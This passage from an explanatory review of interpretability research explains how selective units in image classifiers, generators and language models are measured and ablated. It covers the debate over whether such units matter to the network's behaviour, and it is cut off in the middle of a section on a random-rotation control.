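# Cases where individually selective units causally control a neural network's behavior

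## Units, selectivity and interventions

An individually selective unit is a single element in a trained neural network that becomes much more active for one recognisable thing, such as beds, trees, airplanes or praise in a product review, than for others. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have been finding such units since the early 2010s. The units develop during training without anyone programming them in. For example, a network trained to sort photographs by the kind of place they show can develop a unit that is active on beds, even though none of its training labels names a bed.

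Researchers disagree about whether such units affect the network's behavior, which is a separate question from whether they are selective. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it harms the network's performance. In other experiments, the best known from 2017 to 2020, researchers switched selective units off or forced them on and got specific effects: classifiers got worse at recognizing a few classes of image, trees disappeared from generated pictures, and generated reviews became hostile. These networks are now old (image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG-16, an early family of image generators, and a recurrent language model), but researchers ask much the same questions about neurons in recent language models.

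### What counts as a unit

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The image classifiers usually use the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activity, a single number for each input to the network. A hidden unit is any unit between the network's input and its output.

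In a convolutional layer, the standard kind in the image networks discussed here, a unit is a small filter that slides across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its output is a grid of numbers called a feature map, which forms one channel of the layer's output. The VGG-16 network that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, each a 14 by 14 grid, so a single unit produces 196 numbers for every image. Morcos and colleagues and the other image studies count the whole feature map as one unit, so removing a unit silences one filter everywhere in the image.

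A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A unit is one entry in that list, and its value, called its activity, changes as the network reads. The model in Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, has 4,096 units and updates them at every byte, which in plain English text means every character. Most current language models are transformers, which have no hidden state of this sort. In the literature on transformers, a "neuron" is one unit of a fully connected layer that runs separately at each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

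### Measuring selectivity

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, compares a unit's favourite class with everything else. Average the unit's activity over the test images of each class (for a convolutional unit, average over the feature map first). Take the highest class average and call it *a*. Take the mean over all the other classes and call it *b*. Then

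index = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a unit has a mean activity of 6 on bedrooms and 2 on all other classes. Its selectivity index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so 0.6 and 0.2 would also give 0.5. It stays between 0 and 1 because the ReLU prevents negative activities.

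The index can be misleading. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. A unit that responds strongly to two classes can also score almost as high as a unit that responds to only one. For example, if a unit averages 6 on two classes and 0 on the rest, its index is 0.8 with ten classes and above 0.99 with 365, because the response to the second class is averaged with 363 zeros. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compute the index separately for every class, so the response to the second class can still be seen.

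A different score applies when a concept has a location in the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had marked where each of nearly 1,200 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They ran the images through a network and set a threshold for each unit that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, marked the pixels above the threshold, and compared them with the pixels that people had marked. The intersection over union (IoU) score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.

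Suppose a bed covers 20 pixels of a 10-by-10-pixel picture. The unit is strongly active on 10 pixels, 6 of which lie on the bed. The intersection is 6, the union is 10 + 20 − 6 = 24, and the score is 6/24 = 0.25. The published score is the sum of the intersections over all pictures divided by the sum of the unions. If the unit is also strongly active on 4 pixels of a second picture with no bed in it, the score falls to 6/28, about 0.21.

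Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its intersection-over-union (IoU) score exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the highlighted units score only about 0.3. The objection to the threshold is reasonable, but scores are low partly because of how IoU is calculated. A unit that counts as strongly active on 0.5% of positions cannot score more than about 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of all pixels, even if every strongly active pixel falls within the concept. Scores from different papers are also not directly comparable, because later work changed the method. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) chooses the most informative activity level for each pairing of unit and concept, while the 2020 study sets the level at the top 1% and gets its concept regions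 from a segmentation program.

### Classes and concepts

A unit can be selective for a concept without being selective for any one output class. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied classifies images into 365 place categories, which include "bedroom" but not "bed". Beds appear in bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so a unit that detects beds very well responds to images from several classes, which lowers its class selectivity index.

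The VGG-16 in the 2020 study has an airplane unit of this kind. The network's training classes include airfields, hangars and runways, but not airplanes. The unit's IoU for airplanes is only 0.09, but Bau and colleagues could distinguish airliners and warplanes from everything else in a separate set of object photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy by applying a simple threshold to the unit's peak activity.

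This matters for the dispute because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and wrote that they had not examined selectivity for features. Image generators, and a language model that reads and writes reviews, do not sort their inputs into labelled classes, so the units of interest in these networks are selective for concepts.

### Why a match does not show use

Both scores are based on observing the network as it runs. A unit can score well on either and contribute nothing, because its contribution depends on how later layers use its output. Those layers may multiply the output by weights close to zero, or get the same information from several other units. The unit may also respond to something that appears with beds in photographs, such as pillows, and match beds only by association.

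In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted blend of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But a network that reverses the rotation before its next layer gives exactly the same answers as the original. The match between units and concepts is therefore a property of the trained units that random blends mostly lack, but the network's accuracy does not require it.

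In an image generator, a tree unit is active before there is any picture, so it cannot be detecting trees. Bau and colleagues warn in *GAN Dissection* that a unit that correlates strongly with an object in the output might not cause it. The 2023 chapter proposes that a unit should be said to represent a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and plays the concept's part in the network's computation. Testing the second condition requires intervening on the network.

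### Ablation, clamping and insertion

Ablation holds a unit's output at a fixed value, usually zero, without retraining the network. The experimenter then compares the network's performance before and after. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's weights and bias to zero, which makes its output zero on every input, while Morcos and colleagues overwrite its activity directly.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and researchers have tried several substitutes: the component's average activity, its activity on some other input, or the constant that does the least harm. If the unit rarely takes the fixed value, later layers receive a combination of values unlike any in training, which may cause some of the damage otherwise attributed to the lost information. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the average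 in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. Holding units at their average did more damage, so they used zero throughout. One plausible reason is that a ReLU unit already outputs zero when it is inactive. For a unit whose activity ranges from −1 to 1, however, zero may be an ordinary intermediate value that does not turn the unit off.

Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value while the network runs, to see what that value produces. Ablation is, strictly, clamping at zero, and some papers call it that, but clamping is otherwise used to supply a signal rather than remove one. Radford and colleagues fixed one unit of their language model at −1 or +1 at every step while the model wrote reviews, and then read the reviews.

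Insertion is an intervention used on image generators. Each unit in these networks has a feature map, so the experimenter can force the unit to a high value at one location and leave the rest of the map unchanged. Bau and colleagues do this with sets of units and check whether a new object appears at that location in the finished image.

### Needed, and enough

Ablation removes a unit to test whether it is necessary for an effect, while clamping and insertion supply the unit to test whether it is enough to produce the effect. Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they inhibit or activate a brain circuit, and *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, a review of their methods, adds that redundant circuits make the results harder to interpret.

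Units are redundant when they carry the same information. If two units each signal "bed" and later layers need only one of them, removing one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but forcing one on is sufficient to make the network behave as if it had seen a bed. If later layers instead require both, removing either one abolishes the effect, and forcing on only one does nothing. Because of redundancy, a harmless ablation is weak evidence that a unit is idle. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several at once starts to disrupt the prediction.

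Some of this work uses "enough" in another sense that is easy to confuse with the first. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons sufficient when the model's prediction largely survives ablation of the other neurons in the same layers (except a few that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts). Bau and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020, keeping only a class's most important units in one layer of a classifier. In these tests, the chosen units keep their natural activity while the units around them are silenced. This shows that the chosen units can carry an effect that the input already triggers, but not that activating them would create the effect when the input does not.

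Patching, which is related to ablation, replaces a unit's activity with the value it had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions of patching test different things. Copying activity from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that activity is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into a normal run tests whether the original activity was needed.

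A unit can also be necessary for one behavior without being specialized for it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment in which researchers removed a processor's transistors one at a time and tested whether video games would still start. Some removals stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to depend on in a way the others did not, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

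Ablation has a broader limit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) observes that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. The result therefore concerns only how that network depends on that unit. Testing whether networks in general need to develop selective units requires training new networks under pressure not to develop them.

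### Two ways to count the damage

After an ablation in a classifier, the experimenter can measure the loss of accuracy over all test images (the overall accuracy drop) or over the images of one class (the class accuracy drop). Each ablation yields one class accuracy drop per class.

When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the mean of the drops in class accuracy. Suppose there are *K* classes with *n* images each, and ablation reduces the number of correct answers in class *i* by *d*ᵢ. Accuracy on that class drops by *d*ᵢ/*n*, and overall accuracy drops by (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / (*K* × *n*), which is the mean of the class drops. For example, with three classes of 100 images and losses of 30, 3 and −3 correct answers (ablation sometimes helps a class slightly), the class drops are 30, 3 and −3 percentage points, with a mean of 10. The overall drop is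 30 images out of 300, which is also 10 points. If the classes had different numbers of images, the larger ones would count for more in the overall drop.

When there are many classes, a large loss on one class barely changes the mean accuracy. In a 365-class problem, a 50-point loss confined to one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, about 0.14 of a point. Zhou and colleagues therefore also record each unit's largest class accuracy drop. This figure should be compared with a baseline, since the worst of 365 results will usually look bad by chance alone. Papers also differ in how they define accuracy on a class. The 2020 study scores each class as a two-way choice between that class and all the rest, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, whereas guessing among 365 classes gives 0.27%.

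## The finding that selectivity does not predict a unit's importance

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why some networks generalize, meaning they do well on examples they never saw in training, while others only memorize their training examples. They guessed that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network needs. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and then removed units one after another in random order. Accuracy fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalized best also withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst.

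So networks that generalize well depend less on single units. This raised the question of whether removing clearly class-selective units, which researchers had been singling out for study, does more damage than removing other units.

### The test

Morcos and colleagues used three networks. The first was a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They describe it as having two hidden layers, although their appendix lists four layer sizes. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The third and largest was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

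For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index, held the unit's output at zero, and recorded the change in the network's loss on the test images. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct class. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it can rise before any answer changes from right to wrong, but here it was still averaged over all classes.

They compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

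### The correlations

In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, and removing a highly selective unit often did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so less selective units tended to be more important. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

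Morcos and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each layer of the two convolutional networks. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no correlation. The later layers matter more for the dispute because selectivity rises with depth, and most of the units that respond mainly to one class are there. For those units, selectivity did not predict importance. This is a weaker claim than saying that selective units matter less.

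The selectivity index might be picking out the wrong units, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity narrows down the class of the image. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active on every image of one class and inactive on the rest has a selectivity index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is equally active on five classes and inactive on the other five has an index of 0.38 but carries 1 bit. Mutual information was still a poor predictor of importance overall, though they called the results "a little less consistent" because it had some relationship to importance in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

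Researchers who prune networks to make them smaller had already found that the summed absolute size of a filter's weights is a good predictor of how much removing the filter hurts performance. If selectivity were also a good predictor, it should correlate with this sum. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the two in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

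### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a training technique that rescales each unit's activity using its mean and variance over the current batch of examples. CIFAR-10 networks trained without it had many highly selective feature maps, while those trained with it had substantially lower selectivity and higher mutual information. The networks trained with it were also more robust when Morcos and colleagues removed progressively more feature maps. They took this as a hint that batch normalization, which is known to improve networks, also discourages selective units.

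The hint is indirect, since batch normalization also changes many other things about training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later made the same point in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* and trained networks under direct pressure to be less selective. The convolutional networks in the 2018 study used batch normalization unless otherwise noted, so the correlations in the main test come from networks in which highly selective units were already less common than they might have been without it.

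### The 2018 conclusions and their limits

Morcos and colleagues concluded that "individually selective units may not be necessary for strong network performance". They also said that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that it may be misleading to explain a network by studying its most selective units or by generating the image that most excites a unit. They stated all of these claims tentatively and called for further work on each.

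The correlations support the modest version well. They don't show that selective units in general are unimportant, because the correlation could be near zero even if the network depends heavily on some selective units and little on many others. Later remarks by two of the same researchers fit this reading. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a weak but significant correlation of about −0.22 when damage is measured as the largest accuracy drop on any one class, a measure introduced by Zhou and colleagues. The minus sign probably comes from recording a drop as a negative number, since the paper explains that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes while many were unimportant.

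Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for classes, and wrote that it was unclear whether their results would carry over to units selective for other features. They thought it possible because a class is itself a very abstract feature. An early result for a much simpler feature, edge orientation, suggests otherwise. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that removing units highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing units with little selectivity for it.

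### Units that serve one class

A small network shows how a specialized unit can look unimportant. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a perceptron with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to 94.6% accuracy on MNIST, then removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and most of the loss was on the digit 1.

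Meyes and colleagues observe that unit 19 is easy to interpret but no more important than other units, and call this consistent with the 2018 finding. This is weak support, because they computed no selectivity index and inferred that unit 19 represents a single digit from the damage its removal caused, whereas the 2018 study measured selectivity from activity. Comparing units by overall accuracy also understates the importance of a unit that serves only one class. With ten roughly equal classes, removing such a unit can lower overall accuracy by about ten points at most, even if the network can't recognize that class without it.

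Their better evidence is that units can be redundant. When they removed both unit 12 and unit 19, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s in the test set that it could still recognize with either unit missing alone. Removing some pairs of units therefore did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which a study of single removals would miss. They also found that the change in a unit's incoming weights during training was a better guide to its importance than interpretability. Across 21 networks, the more those weights had changed, the more removing the unit tended to harm performance.

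Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, did measure selectivity, with nearly the same index as the 2018 study. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two older ImageNet classifiers, and concentrated on fc6 and fc7, the fully connected hidden layers closest to the output. Each has 4,096 units. They deleted one unit at a time and recorded the percentage change in loss:

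| Network | Correlation in fc6 | Correlation in fc7 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

The fc6 results go further than the 2018 study, which found no relationship in late layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain this. The fc7 correlations are statistically significant, but with 4,096 units even small correlations will be. They are close to zero, which is roughly consistent with the earlier finding.

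Deleting a single unit has a tiny effect. In AlexNet's fc6, deleting one unit with a selectivity index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting another with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. To find out why deletion could help, Kanda and colleagues looked at the 597 units in that layer that had above-median selectivity and whose deletion reduced the loss. Deleting such a unit typically made the network slightly worse at the unit's own category and slightly better at the others. Because there are 999 other categories, the small gains outweigh the decline when performance is averaged over all of them. This is a good explanation of how a unit can be useful for its own category and still count as harmful overall.

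This finding has two limits. First, the test images were the five that the network handled best in each category, so the results are weak evidence about difficult images. Second, the median index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, so many of the units classed as non-selective were selective by ordinary standards. Kanda and colleagues suggest calling them "relatively non-selective". When they deleted many units at once, the networks did best with a mixture of both kinds and worse with only one kind, so their results give no reason to remove all the selective units.

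### Comparing units within a layer

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger argued that the earlier 2018 study had pooled units that should not be compared. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks for each setting. Because they thought removing single units would reveal little in such redundant networks, they used cumulative ablation. They ranked the units by some measure, removed more and more of them from one end of the ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing units in random order.

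Their measure of selectivity compares how often a unit is active on one class with how often it is active overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

selectivity = max over classes *y* of D(P(*T* | *y*) ‖ P(*T*))

Here *T* records whether the unit is active. If a unit is active on every image from one of ten equal-sized classes and inactive on all others, its selectivity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A unit that is active equally often on every class has a selectivity of 0.

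When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random, in line with the 2018 result. Removing the least selective units first did slightly less damage than random removal in the MNIST networks, but not in the FashionMNIST networks. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the more selective or informative units generally did more damage than random removal, and removing the less selective or informative ones generally did less.

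Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points. Three units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, more selective units matter more, and the rank correlation is 1. Over all six units the rank correlation is −0.54, because the early layer is both less selective and more important. Real networks have both of these properties. In all three networks of the 2018 study, removals in early layers did more damage than removals in late ones.

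This is a problem for pooled correlations, but it can't fully explain the 2018 result. Morcos and colleagues analyzed the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found negative correlations in early layers and none in later ones. If the paradox fully explained their result, the correlations within layers should have been positive. The explanation fits their MNIST network better, because they reported only a pooled correlation of 0.095 for it, and the relationship within layers could be stronger. Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Amjad and colleagues got inconclusive results in networks trained with it, and in networks whose units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU.

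Part of the positive result may also be fairly trivial. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 units were ever active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others did almost nothing. A unit that is never active scores zero on selectivity and has no effect when removed, so a layer with many such units will show a correlation between selectivity and importance regardless of how the active units behave. The fourth layer shows why removing units one at a time can mislead. About 100 of its highest-ranked units were enough for full accuracy, but disabling the network required removing about 250.

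Leavitt and Morcos describe the work of Amjad and colleagues as confirming the 2018 finding for single units while suggesting, from cumulative ablation, that selectivity is beneficial. The claim about cumulative ablation is fair for ReLU networks examined layer by layer, but the claim about single units is a mistake, because Amjad and colleagues report only cumulative ablations. Amjad and colleagues also did not generally reproduce the earlier finding that holding units at their average does more damage than holding them at zero. Which was worse depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of removal. The original comparison was also a cumulative ablation, on CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence for preferring zero everywhere.

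### Later tests

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) returned to the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. At different points in training, they removed channels cumulatively, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Throughout training, random removal did more damage in the early and intermediate parts of the network, while removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the last of its four modules. The 2018 study had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in late layers of the same kind of network, so the result for late layers seems to depend on whether one removes units one at a time or in groups.

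The new results were about timing. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell back in all but the last module. In the early and intermediate modules, removing selective channels hurt performance more in the first epochs than later, though still less than removing random channels. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that many selective units in a finished network are left over from an earlier stage of training, when they were more useful.

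Recent papers on language models provide related evidence, though they do not repeat the 2018 test. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single readable unit barely changed a model's predictions, and attributes this to redundancy.

Single-unit damage may also be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares importance scores from two halves of the same data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. This kind of noise pulls any correlation between selectivity and damage towards zero. It could have weakened the correlations that came out near zero, but the damage scores behind the 2018 CIFAR-10 result must have contained some real signal to produce a correlation of −0.428.

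*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. Switching off the 28 neurons whose estimated impact differed most between one task's examples and random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Switching off 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, barely changed performance. The first set was selective for a task, but its neurons were chosen by their estimated impact on the model, so the result doesn't show that selective activity alone would have identified them.

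## Single-unit ablation in image classifiers, scored class by class

In the same year that Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity does not predict its importance, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test but scored each class separately. They trained AlexNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 on ImageNet (1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes) and Places (1.6 million in 365 kinds of scene). They then removed one unit at a time and measured accuracy on held-out validation images, with 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places.

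Most of the detailed results come from the AlexNet trained on Places, and especially from conv5, its last convolutional layer, which has 256 units.

### The bed and waterfall units

Unit 115 in conv5 is most active on beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 200 images per class, the network lost 46 correct answers on youth hostels and 30 on bedrooms. These two classes account for roughly half of the overall drop of about 146 images out of 73,000, though rounding in the overall accuracies makes that share uncertain.

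Removing a unit that is most active on waterfalls did more damage. Accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points, the largest drop in any class from removing a single unit in the layer. Accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell.

The AlexNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results. One of its units is most active on trade signs against a white background, and removing it did the most damage to the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. These objects often carry lettering but otherwise have little in common. Removing a unit that is most active on wheels hurt classes in which wheels are an important part of the object. In both cases, removing the unit hurt classes that share a feature it responds to, even when that feature is not itself a class.

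These examples were hand-picked, but the pattern is common. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Accuracy on a few classes rose slightly with each removal, and Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit.

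They also removed units in sequence. For each class, they removed the unit whose removal reduced accuracy on that class the most, then repeated the search among the remaining units. On average across all classes, removing 5 units this way lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40. For some classes, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

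### Selectivity and the two kinds of damage

Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from each removal with four properties of the unit:

- class selectivity, the same index as in the earlier study, taking the highest value over all classes;
- class correlation, which is how closely the unit's activity tracks the probability the network gives to a class, again taking the highest value;
- concept alignment, the unit's best IoU score over 1,198 visual concepts;
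- the L1 norm, the summed absolute size of the unit's weights.

The signs of these correlations are easy to misread because a drop in accuracy counts as a negative number. Suppose three units have selectivities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Removing each one separately changes overall accuracy by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 points, and accuracy on its worst-hit class by −5, −10 and −20 points. Selectivity then has a rank correlation of +1 with the overall change and −1 with the worst-class change, which means that removing a more selective unit does less harm overall but more harm to its worst-hit class.

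The real data show the same pattern, though less perfectly. Ablating units that score high on class selectivity, class correlation or concept alignment tends to do less overall damage, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage to the worst-affected class. This last relationship is weaker for concept alignment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes, as the bed unit does. Ablating units with a large L1 norm tends to do more damage by both measures.

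The strength of the link with selectivity is less clear. Zhou and colleagues call it particularly strong, but Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, describe the same result as a weak correlation. They suggest it is weak because the selectivity index ignores how active a unit is. Removing a weakly active unit takes away a much smaller signal than removing a highly active one with the same index. When Hayne and colleagues removed groups of units from four image classifiers, the most damaging groups were both highly selective and highly active.

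Another possible problem is that the correlations cover all the units in the AlexNet trained on Places, apparently without separating the layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger's objection to pooled correlations therefore applies here too. If removing units in later layers causes larger class drops, some of the correlation would reflect depth.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) suggests that weight size isn't a simple guide to importance either. It grouped the neurons of two ResNets by weight, removed one group at a time and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, removing the top 10% reduced accuracy to about chance, and retraining did not restore it, though the networks recovered from losing any other group. But the permanent damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully after losing other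 high-weight neurons.

### Predicting which class suffers most

Removing a selective unit could badly hurt some class for reasons unrelated to what the unit responds to. To test for a connection, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class each removal would hurt most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights, fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to the conv5 units of three copies, and tested it on the units of the other two. The regression took a unit's full list of scores on one property, such as its selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and predicted the class that removing the unit would hurt most.

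| Property used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 38.08% |
| Class correlation | 38.28% |
| Concept alignment | 38.67% |
| Average of all three predictions | 39.06% |

Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. The classifier also had only 768 training units from three networks, or about two per class. Zhou and colleagues conclude that concept alignment does better than the other two properties, but on the 512 test units, the scores correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions. A difference of three units is too small to justify preferring one property to another.

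Random guessing may be too easy a baseline. If some classes are fragile, they will be the worst hit after many different removals, and a classifier could score well by guessing those classes without learning anything about individual units. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports weak evidence of this from removing random sets of units from three small convolutional networks with only ten classes each. In two of the networks, the classes that were hardest for the intact network also tended to lose the most accuracy. Even though the evidence is weak, the score for always guessing the most common answer would have been a useful comparison, and Zhou and colleagues do not report it.

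The 38% is also not the share of units for which ablating a unit does the most damage to the class it is most selective for. The regression can learn indirect associations, for example that units aligned with beds tend to matter for youth hostels. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the damaged class in this study is not always the class the unit was selective for. That is a fair objection to calling a unit "the bedroom unit", but the mismatch is to be expected if units respond to concepts that several classes share.

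### How large a drop can chance produce?

Each unit's largest class drop is the worst of 365 noisy results, so it tends to be large even when the unit has no real effect on any class. Removing a unit is deterministic, so the noise comes from which 200 photographs of each class happen to be in the validation set and how many of them the network only just gets right or wrong.

As a hypothetical, suppose that removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class. It disturbs the network's scores slightly, so that in every class 4% of images flip at random from right to wrong and another 4% flip from wrong to right. Each image then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the number of correct answers, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The standard deviation of the change in accuracy over 200 images is

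√(0.08 / 200) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

Most classes would therefore change by less than 2 points. But the largest of 365 independent results from a normal distribution is typically about 2.9 standard deviations from the average, so the worst-hit class would appear to lose about 6 points even if the unit had no specific effect on any class.

Smaller validation sets make this worse. ImageNet's has only 50 images per class, so with the same flip rate the standard deviation is 4 points. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and the largest of 1,000 results is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the worst-hit class would lose about 13 points by chance. A 10-point drop on a single class is therefore much weaker evidence on ImageNet than on Places.

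The drops in the best-known examples are far too large to be due to chance. In this hypothetical, a 23-point drop is more than 11 standard deviations from zero, and a 50-point drop is 25. The finding that more than half of the conv5 units each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when ablated is less secure, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it. For the worst-hit class to lose 10 points by chance in a typical case, almost a quarter of all images would have to change between right and wrong, about 12% each way, because one unit out of 256 was missing. Chance could more easily push a unit with a real drop of 6 or 7 points over the 10-point threshold. The flips are also unlikely to be spread evenly over classes, and a class with many borderline images would have larger chance drops than the calculation allows for.

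If chance were the main cause, flips in the two directions would be equally common, and the largest gains would be about as large as the largest losses. But Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as slight, while the losses reach 50 points. The damaged classes also match what the units respond to, which chance wouldn't produce. The prediction test extends this argument beyond the chosen examples, because no property of a unit could predict which class was hit worst if chance alone determined it.

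The sequential removals have a similar problem, with less evidence against it. At each step, Zhou and colleagues chose the most damaging of about 250 units. In the hypothetical, the largest of that many chance drops is also nearly 6 points, so five such choices could produce much of a 28-point loss without any real specialization. The comparison with random removals doesn't rule this out, because those units were not chosen for the damage they did. Choosing the units on half of the images and measuring the loss on the other half would fix the problem, but the paper does not describe such a split. The true losses from removing 5 and 10 units are probably smaller than the published figures.

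### The random-rotation control

Zhou and colleagues (2018) included a control to test whether removing a single unit hurts particular classes more than removing an arbitrary blend of units. In an extended version of the *Network Dissection* study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had asked a parallel question about interpretability, namely whether interpretable units reflect a special alignment of the network's feature space.

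To remove a random direction, Zhou and colleagues applied a rotation similar to the one in *Network Dissection*, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the activities of all 256 conv5 units. They then set one new coordinate to zero and rotated back, so the later layers received the original activities with that direction removed.

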